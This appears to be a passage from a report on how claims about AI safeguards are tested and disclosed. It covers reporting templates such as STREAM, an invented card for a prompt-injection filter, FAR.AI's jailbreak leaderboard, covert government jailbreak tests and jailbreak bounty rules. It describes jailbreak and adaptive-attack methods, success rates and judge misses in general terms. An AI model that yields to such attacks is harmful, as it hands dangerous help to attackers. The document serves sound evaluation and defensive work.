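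*What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the Canadian government's advice and comes from ISED, the department that houses Canada's AI safety institute. It says evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89% (which matches the Wilson formula), so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

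ISED is more cautious about jailbreaks. It advises evaluators to withhold from the public any part of the method that could help an attacker, but to share it with the developer and trusted government bodies. Evaluators who read this advice broadly could justify publishing almost nothing about an attack, leaving out even the attacker's budget and stopping rule, which are safe to disclose.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a document for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring, record each change to the method, and check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. These steps would improve a security test, but the network explicitly excludes "safeguard or 'red-team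 testing'", even where software can do it automatically. It also excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results. The document therefore doesn't cover a company's test of a prompt injection filter for an agent, which is both a safeguard test and an agent test.

### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues published the first version in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. It has 28 items in six groups. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for a security claim.

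| Group | Items | What they cover | Equivalent for a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, a sample question | Threat model and a sample attack |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, scoring method, human or automated graders | Scenario counts, definition of success, judge |
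| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, efforts to get the model's best performance | Product version, attacker's effort |
| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions | Attack success rate with its interval, null arm |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it | Null arm, though the comparison is a different one |
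| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | What the developer decided because of the test |

Each item has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs. For safeguards, the minimum is to list those that were active and state whether anyone tried to bypass them. Full credit also requires an account of how hard they tried. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose red team spent 240 person-hours developing ways to bypass safeguards, then 12 more on one test where the model often refused.

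A grader gives one point for an item that meets both requirements, half a point for one that meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item that applies, so a high total is not enough. The information must also be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

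Some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This is called third-party attestation. For a jailbreak test, the institute could confirm that it had seen the best attack and that the reported success rate matched the logs. Readers would learn much more from a specific statement, such as "we reran the attack 40 times and it succeeded 31 times", than from "we received the details".

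### Grading real reports with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Some of STREAM's 28 items are alternatives to each other, such as the questions about human graders and those about automated graders, and the comparison used 23 items.

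At least one report fully satisfied eight of these items, and at least one partly satisfied another eight. No report met the other seven. These included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance from the model, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. The best that any one company did on a single test was much lower than this combined result:

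| Report | Items at least partly satisfied on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic often left different things out of their reports. On a virology test that all three used, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one to omit human scores.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a version with one correct answer per question. The report left out the harder version that the test's designers recommend, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The designers published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the easier version hid the newer model's improvement. Two defences can likewise look equally strong when they are tested only against easy attacks.

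Three reports are too few to describe the industry, and they are now more than a year old. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. To limit their bias, they first graded most of the tests separately in pairs, then settled disagreements as a group and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of the grades.

### Evaluation Cards

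Reuel and colleagues published Evaluation Cards in June 2026. They started with 748 papers and kept 52 that proposed ways to conduct or report AI evaluations, all published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, and the team sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, execution, maintenance, and publication. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed to know before they could use a result.

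Software assembles each Evaluation Card from a public archive of test results, automatically written descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models, so nobody has to fill it in by hand. It also files each score under a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to the subset and the scoring rule. For Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, this would keep a model's results on graphical interfaces separate from its results on coding.

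The software then computes four signals:

| Signal | Question for the reader | What the software checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun this? | Whether the report gives the randomness setting and maximum output length, plus the test software, plan and limits for agents | Ignores other settings that affect a rerun |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | The share of 28 fields that have an entry | Measures whether the information is there, not whether the test was good |
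| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether it came from the developer or someone else | Relies on how the reporters describe themselves |
| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Whether scores differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Ignores sampling error |

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark scored by both the developer and a third party, the third parties reported 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers reported none.

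Median completeness was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. This figure probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented. Many of the fields come from automatically written descriptions, and the software had found one for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably lacks one, and would score badly even if its original paper explained everything.

Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had scores reported by only one party, often an outside leaderboard rather than the developer. Just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. But a single report can't be checked against another, and reports often differ. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

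The audit provides little evidence about defences, since the archive mostly holds benchmark scores for models and not vendors' claims about their filters. Still, the 0% figure for developers suggests that product announcements would probably do badly too, since they usually contain less detail than a benchmark report.

Evaluation Cards have no letter grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness. The only penalty for leaving a field blank is that readers can see the blank. Reuel and colleagues chose this design to expose reporting choices rather than enforce a standard. STREAM, by contrast, sets a clear bar for whether a report allows outside scrutiny, but someone has to read the report and grade it.

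### The gap for defence claims

The table compares the templates on five facts that readers need about a defence. For Evaluation Cards, it covers only the four signals.

| Template | Counts | Uncertainty | Attack adaptivity | Null arm | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: effort spent bypassing safeguards | Partly: results with other safeguards, or a statement that there are none | No |
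| Canadian guidance, ISED | Not listed, but needed for the interval | Yes | Partly: type of user, and one attempt or many | No | No |
| Network guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Advice on test size | Interpretation of results is out of scope | Out of scope | No: suggests human or AI baselines | No |
| Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | No signal | No signal | No signal | No signal | No signal |

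STREAM comes closest, but a company could satisfy it without revealing whether the attacker adapted to the defence. None of the four templates has an item for how much legitimate work the defence blocked.

These templates are designed mainly for tests of what a model can do. Someone testing whether a model can design a pathogen doesn't need to know how often a filter blocks harmless requests. The attacker's effort has a closer parallel in the tester's effort, because a careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless, just as a weak attacker can make a poor defence look strong. STREAM's items on elicitation would therefore need only modest changes, but the items on utility would have to be new.

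Researchers have already written most of the missing items. The 2019 checklist for image classifiers covers adaptive attacks, and the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues published in June 2026 covers completed tasks, delay and requests for approval. A template for defence claims could combine these with STREAM's items on counts, uncertainty and judges.

### A card for an invented defence

Hedgerow 2.3 is an invented filter that checks emails for hidden instructions before an AI assistant reads them. All the names and figures on its card are made up. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula for single rates and the paired formula for differences.

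| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With Hedgerow on, an attacker who knew how it worked and had 50 attempts broke 15% of test scenarios. With it off, the figure was 55%. |
| System tested | Hedgerow 2.3 at its default threshold, with the email assistant Orrin 4.1. The developer froze both before testing began. |
| Not covered | Attachments, calendar invitations and jailbreaks by the user |
| Threat model | A stranger who can email the user and wants confidential text from the mailbox |
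| Attacker | A language model with Hedgerow's technical description. After each attempt it saw the assistant's reply and whether Hedgerow had blocked the email. It kept notes from one scenario to the next. |
| Budget and stopping rule | Up to 50 attempts per scenario, stopping at the first success |
| Counts | 120 scenarios, covering 34 techniques |
| Definition of success | Any planted confidential text reaches the attacker, in any form |
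| Judge | A program searched outgoing messages for the text. Staff read 200 randomly chosen attempts from the 5,100 in unbroken scenarios with Hedgerow on, and found no missed leaks. |
| Result | 18 of 120 scenarios broken: 15% (10–22%) |
| Result by number of attempts | 9 scenarios broken after 10 attempts, 14 after 25, 18 after 50 |
| Best single attack | Succeeded in 31 of 40 repeat runs: 78% (62–88%) |
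| Null arm | A fresh attacker with the same budget broke 66 of the same 120 scenarios with Hedgerow off: 55% (46–64%). It broke 51 that held with Hedgerow on, and 3 broke only with Hedgerow on. The difference is 40 points (30–50). |
| Positive control | A known injection succeeded in 20 of 20 runs with Hedgerow off |
| Static test | 2 of 400 published injections succeeded with Hedgerow on, and 24 with it off |
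| Legitimate tasks | 470 of 500 completed with Hedgerow off, 455 with it on. Hedgerow caused 21 failures and 6 tasks succeeded only with it on, a net loss of 3 points (1–5). |
| False positives | 60 of 20,000 harmless emails blocked: 0.3% (0.2–0.4%) |
| Delay and expense | 0.2 seconds per email on average, over 1.1 seconds for the slowest 5%; $0.40 per 1,000 emails |
| Other tests | The developer registered the plan beforehand and ran no other security tests of version 2.3 |
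| Tester | Hedgerow's own staff |
| Withheld | The wording of the best attack. A government AI institute reran it and confirmed the success rate in an attached statement. |

The vendor could have used the static test alone to advertise, truthfully, that 99.5% of attacks fail against Hedgerow, but 94% of the same attacks fail without it. Hedgerow's result on the adaptive test looks worse, but it is better evidence that the filter works, because the attacker broke far more scenarios when Hedgerow was off than when it was on.

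The entries also show two weaknesses. The attacker was still breaking new scenarios when its attempts ran out, so with more attempts it would probably break more than 15% of them. The check on the judge is also too small. Finding no missed leaks in 200 attempts is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, or about 76 missed leaks among the 5,100 attempts. The judge might miss a leak if the assistant encoded the text, for example. If just 20 of those leaks were in separate scenarios not already counted as broken, the number of broken scenarios would more than double. The developer could cheaply enlarge the check by having people read more of the logs.

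Whether Hedgerow is worth buying depends on the customer. Someone who gets 100 emails a day would lose about two harmless ones a week. A law firm might accept that but still refuse to let the assistant send emails without approval, since an attacker who finds the best attack succeeds about three times in four. A shop that uses the assistant to sort delivery notices might consider the lost emails a bigger problem than the attacks.

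### Objections to templates

A developer can complete every item in a disclosure template and still have run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer built the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer that never compared its automated grader with people, or that tested under only one set of conditions, can still get full credit for the relevant item by briefly explaining why.

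For a defence, the form should ask for facts instead of labels. Anyone who changed a few words can answer yes to "Was the attack adaptive?" It is harder to give a misleading answer to "How many attempts did the attacker have, and what did it see after each one?" A dishonest company can still lie, but a specific false statement is easier to disprove than a vague one.

Low uptake is a more serious problem. Reuel and colleagues say that developers have never widely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand, and none of the benchmarks they audited had an entry in the field for a preregistered plan. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, have incomplete documentation. Automatic extraction avoids the paperwork, but it can only collect what someone has published, so it cannot supply a false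 positive rate that the vendor never measured.

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and McCaslin and colleagues describe such standards as widely adopted across machine learning conferences. Researchers have a reason to complete the checklist because they want their papers accepted. Vendors have no similar reason unless a customer or regulator gives them one.

Most of the expense of an evaluation card comes from the test, and small firms may object that only a large laboratory can afford it. Hedgerow's adaptive test needed at most 12,000 attempts (120 scenarios, 50 attempts, two arms), which would cost $1,200 at ten cents each. Reading 200 logs at three minutes each takes ten hours. Human red-teamers would cost far more, and a small firm may struggle to find a government institute willing to examine its attacks. ISED says disclosure should be in proportion to the system's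 risk. A firm that can afford only 30 scenarios can still publish a useful card. If none of them breaks, it can report that the true rate of broken scenarios is probably under 10%, and customers can decide whether that is good enough.

Completeness scores are easy to game because they usually count every field equally. A vendor could fill in 26 of 28 fields, omit the adaptive test and the false positive rate, and advertise a card that is 93% complete. ISED warns that overly rigid templates encourage this kind of behaviour. Reuel and colleagues reduce the temptation by not ranking benchmarks, but they still give each one a score between 0 and 1, which anyone can use to rank them. STREAM's requirement that a report satisfy every applicable item is a better safeguard, because a good answer on one item can't make up for a missing answer on another. A card for defences could apply that rule to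 a few essential fields, such as the counts, the attacker's budget, the null arm and the loss of utility, and leave the rest optional.

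## Who runs the test

Hedgerow's invented card lists the developer's own staff as the tester, and developers of real defences also mostly test their own products. A developer can instead commission an outside firm, or an outsider can test the product without asking permission. These arrangements differ in who controls the attacks, the funding and the publication of results.

| | In-house | Commissioned | Independent |
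|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacks | The developer | Usually the outside firm, within limits the developer sets | The tester |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The tester, a donor, a government or the tester's other customers |
| Who can stop publication | The developer | Often the developer, depending on the contract | Usually nobody, though a vendor may sue or cut off access |
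| What the tester can see | Everything, including filter scores and the model's internal activity | Whatever the contract allows | Mostly what a customer sees |

### Access and independence

In-house testers are best placed to work out what stopped an attack, because they can switch a safeguard off and repeat the attack. Someone who buys access gets the model and its filters as one package and can't tell which of them stopped it. In-house tests can also produce unflattering results, as Anthropic's did with a stronger coding attacker, but Anthropic decided whether to publish them.

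The contract for a commissioned test matters more than what the test is called. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually give outsiders confidential access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the work's timing, scope and publication.

Independent testers may have something to sell. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank models by how well they resist attacks, using the red-teaming tool of a company that sells AI security and so benefits from poor scores. Other testers depend on the industry's goodwill. The consortium MLCommons tested 39 AI systems with version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and removed the vendors' names from the results. No system scored better on resistance to jailbreaks than on ordinary safety. That finding is useful to researchers, but it doesn't help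 someone choose between the systems.

Governments can test with or without a vendor's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute works with laboratories. Its researcher Xander Davies reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that every system it tested could still be broken, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested covertly. It published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) summarises the method. GAO picked the four most used platforms, randomly assigned one of two attack scenarios to each, and got a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours. The results label the platforms only as A to D, so buyers can't use them to choose between platforms either.

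### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, names the companies whose models it tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak components that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

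The harmful requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full 72.

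| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63: 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | 385: 77% (73–80%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18: 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 231: 46% (42–51%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0–0.4%) | 0 (0–0.8%) | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 (0–0.4%) | 0 (0–0.8%) | Over $14,000, if one exists |

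The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. For the random combinations, they are more informative than such intervals usually are in this field, because FAR.AI drew the combinations at random from a list of possible attacks. The interval therefore describes a real population, though FAR.AI built the list itself. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws is still a modest result. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 out of 100 million.

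The intervals for the expert-guided set are harder to interpret because one person chose all 500 combinations. Many of the 385 that broke Grok share the same building blocks, so they are not 385 separate weaknesses. Even so, a combination chosen by the expert was about 26 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Gemini, so a company that tested only random combinations would badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

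FAR.AI also ran a control, sending each request ten times with no jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Fable answered none, so the jailbreaks were clearly responsible for most of the harm. The test lacks harmless requests. Fable's filters blocked every plain harmful request before the model could reply, but a system that blocked all questions about chemistry would do just as well on this leaderboard. The rival index that Artificial Analysis launched in December with *Toward a safer future* (2026) counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones.

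### A price for something nobody found

For the two models that broke, the average cost is simply what FAR.AI spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the other two, that would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead. After n failed combinations, its upper bound of 3/n means that an attacker would have to try at least n/3 on average:

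lower bound on average cost = cost of testing one combination × n ÷ 3

They describe the resulting $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. This is slightly overstated, because the formula sets a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. The same $14,200 appears for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, even though the models' prices differ, so it looks more like a shared cap than a cost calculated for each case.

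All of these prices exclude labour and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and they depend on the method used to calculate them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and calls that domain the model's weakest. The technical report also uses a second method, which discounts near-duplicates and assumes that the attacker screens combinations cheaply and stops at the first reliable one. Cyber costs $206 by that method, more than any of the other three domains in which Grok broke. The order of the models is the same under both methods, so the prices are better for comparing models than for estimating a criminal's budget.

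### The judge's misses

FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, far too few to produce a false universal jailbreak, which requires 54 successes out of 72. But it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it consistently missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

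That may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided set produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The judge probably does better on the full, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak gets. Timm and colleagues also note that its error rates were similar for Grok and Gemini, which makes the comparison between those two more reliable than the counts themselves.

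For Claude and GPT, they labelled 100 random answers each from older models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first counted five successful jailbreaks, all from GPT-5.5 and all missed by the judge, but a second review reversed all five and left none. The reviewers worked blind, but they saw only answers on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so their review could raise the agreement between judge and humans (it rose from 86% to 89%) but could not lower it.

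### What the Minimal Standard can certify

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can easily find a combination of known techniques that reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of weak safeguards, and one reliable jailbreak is enough to fail, however the tester found it. FAR.AI argues that competitors already use defences that would have stopped such a jailbreak.

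Passing is much weaker evidence. The test covers requests typed into a chat, not agents that read hostile web pages, so it has no bearing on prompt injection. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that queries a model repeatedly and adapts to its replies, because running such a search for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. The test is therefore static despite its 1,500 attacks, and when Nasr and colleagues repeated static tests with adaptive attackers, the original results proved badly misleading.

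On 29 July, FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 August, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), stating that someone had found one and that it got the model to help with cyberattacks. The article doesn't treat the two findings as contradictory, and they aren't, because FAR.AI had called its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A vendor that quotes FAR.AI's result without that caveat would be making a claim that FAR.AI does not make.

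Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the companies at the bottom of the table, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He has a point, since FAR.AI did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. But 231 reliable jailbreaks in these domains are probably not all harmless.

The leaderboard also has a disclosure gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that FAR.AI tests models before release for many frontier developers. The technical report does not name those developers or the leaderboard's funders, so readers can't tell whether any of the four companies is a client. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the counts are far enough apart that a small bias would not matter, but a financial auditor would still have to disclose such a relationship.

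### Disputes over conventional security products

Antivirus vendors and their testers have argued about these issues for decades. In 2008 they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which adopted a standard for running tests in 2018. A tester that follows the standard publishes a plan in advance, notifies the vendors, lets them comment, and discloses conflicts of interest. AMTSO reports whether the tester followed this procedure but doesn't certify the quality of the test, so a tester can comply while using easy attacks.

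In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued the testing company NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a poor result for Falcon, CrowdStrike's main product. A federal judge refused to block the report, but in 2019 NSS Labs settled and retracted the result, admitting that its test was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's preventive features. A vendor's attempt to suppress a test is a bad sign, but the vendor may still be right about the test. Vendors need a chance to correct errors before publication, but they should not be able to block it.

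NSS Labs also sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in 2018. It alleged that the vendors used the standard to organise a boycott of testers who didn't follow it. AMTSO denied this, and NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019 before any court ruled on the allegation. The company closed in 2020.

Some vendors rely on licence terms instead. Programmers call a ban on publishing test results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose 1983 comparison of databases embarrassed Oracle. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without permission, and other software companies copied it. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, to stop using a clause banning unapproved reviews. The court objected to the clause's deceptive wording but did not outlaw such clauses in general. In AI, the equivalent is usually a ban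 on the testing itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher can lose an account for checking a security claim.

A vendor can also decline to be tested. MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, runs a yearly evaluation in which it imitates real attackers and records what each product detects. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had all advertised their 2024 results. In 2025 all three withdrew, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers, and the number of participants fell from 19 to 11. Their reasons may have been genuine, as taking part requires a lot of engineers' time. But if vendors can skip the years in which they expect to do badly, the published results will make products look better than they are. Testers can discourage this by listing the vendors that declined.

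NSS Labs is back in business and has turned to AI. Its *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* announces a method for testing "AI Protection Systems", the controls that companies put around a model. The method covers prompt injection, harmful output, evasion, behaviour under stress, policies and filters, agents' use of tools, audit records and the effect on performance. This list is broader than what most vendors' own tests cover, and the performance test measures one way a defence can make a system less useful. The paper doesn't mention running the same attacks with the product switched off. NSS Labs developed the method with the major vendors, which should prevent another configuration mistake like the one with Falcon but also gives those vendors influence over how their own products are tested. It promised the first reports for late 2026.

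### Auditing the developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed something closer to a financial audit. Outside experts would get secure access to non-public information, check a developer's safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions and how it uses its models internally. The group argues that publishing more information is not enough, because some details are rightly confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway.

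They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
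- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Even a good audit of a defence therefore can't yet rule out that the developer is hiding bad runs. It would still improve on a test like Trajectory Labs', because the auditor would choose what to measure and could ask about unpublished tests. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. For example, an August audit of Claude Code's auto mode would have needed reviewing after the 1 September update.

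The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which is an obvious weakness. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it, and the United States set up a public board to oversee auditors after both companies collapsed. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These measures won't help much while there are few qualified auditors and most of them have worked for the developers or hope to.

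### Jailbreaks that nobody hears about

A claim that no one has found a universal jailbreak is only as reliable as the system for reporting one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe three faults in that system. Many developers have no official channel for reports. Those that have one usually require a non-disclosure agreement, and they grade severity themselves by rules they don't publish.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's programme forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Other developers may not respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok evidence of a universal jailbreak, including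 instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Some secrecy is justified because a criminal could use a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose a limited embargo instead of a permanent ban. They point to Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish at an agreed time. In the longer term, they want a clearing house that takes reports, grades them, warns every affected developer and publishes statistics. Conventional software has had one, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Gleave's organisation sells the kind of testing that such a system would make more visible, though the article discloses his job.

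Copying the conventional system may not be enough. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position* that AI flaws are harder to verify, because doing so may require confidential models or data, and harder to assign, because one attack can affect many models. They conclude that an independent body should oversee reporting. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common severity scale based on what a jailbreak enables, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared scale would make developers' ratings easier to compare, but it would not stop a company from rating its own work too leniently.

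### Can testers stay independent?

Sceptics point out that outside testers need access, and a vendor can withdraw it from anyone who publishes bad news. This limits tests that need early versions, filter scores or a switch to turn the defence off, but it matters less for products on general sale. FAR.AI used the ordinary paid interfaces of all four companies, and GAO's testers did not identify themselves. It would be sensible to have testers who buy the product like any other customer measure the headline attack success rate, and to use cooperative access for the null arm. If a vendor refuses that access, the tester can publish the refusal.

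The other objection is that developers soon train against any public test. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. A minimum standard is partly meant to encourage such training, because a model that has learned to resist well-known attacks is safer than one that hasn't. But the model's next score on those attacks will be poor evidence of how well it resists others. FAR.AI can draw 1,000 new combinations from its 100 million, which helps against memorised prompts but not against a developer that has trained on all 67 building blocks.

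Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by December 2026. In the tracker's test of chemical misuse, a single attempt broke the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect the items, so they have to trust a company that also sells protection and tests models for laboratories. The items aren't entirely private either, because testing a hosted model sends every attack to the developer's servers.

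A tester can measure how much publishing its attacks distorts the results by publishing half of them and replacing the other half for each test. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 1% on the published half and 8% on the new half. If both halves succeeded equally often against older models, the developer has probably trained on the published attacks, and buyers should use the 8% figure.

### What to disclose about the tester

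Suppose Hedgerow's developer now hires an outside firm, the equally invented Larch, to repeat its test. The single word "independent" would tell a buyer very little. These entries would be more useful:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | $60,000 from Hedgerow's developer, agreed before the test and not dependent on the result |
| Other ties | The developer provided 15% of Larch's income last year. Larch sells no filters. |
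| Choice of attacks | Larch chose them. The developer ruled out attachments. |
| Access | Hedgerow's code and scores, and a switch to turn it off. No access to the inside of the assistant's model. |
| Advance notice | The developer knew the dates but had not seen the scenarios. |
| Publication | The developer had 14 days to point out factual errors. It could not block or edit the report. |
| Other tests | Larch also tested version 2.2 in March and published the full results. |

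The 15% might worry some buyers, and the exclusion of attachments should worry anyone who receives invoices by email. Anthropic disclosed who paid for the Trajectory Labs test but not the publication terms, so nobody outside the two companies knows whether Trajectory Labs could have published a bad result.

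## What buyers can enforce

Customers could get answers to such questions by refusing to buy without them, but few do. A buyer who can't tell a good defence from a bad one has no reason to pay more for the good one, so vendors have little reason to pay for a thorough test.

### Hidden quality

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. CyBOK (2024), a project that compiles teaching material on cyber security, gives a version with numbers. A town has 20 similar cars for sale. Ten are good and worth $20,000 each, and ten are "lemons" worth $10,000 each. A car picked at random is worth $15,000 to a buyer who can't tell them apart. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $10,000. The good cars go unsold, although people would have paid $20,000 for a car they knew to be good.

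The same can happen with filters for AI assistants. Two vendors may both advertise that they stop 99% of attacks, one after replaying old attacks for an afternoon and the other after paying specialists to attack its filter for months. A buyer who sees only the 99% will choose the cheaper product. Car buyers find out within a few months what they bought, but a company may not find out whether its filter works, because a filter that has never let an attack through may never have been attacked.

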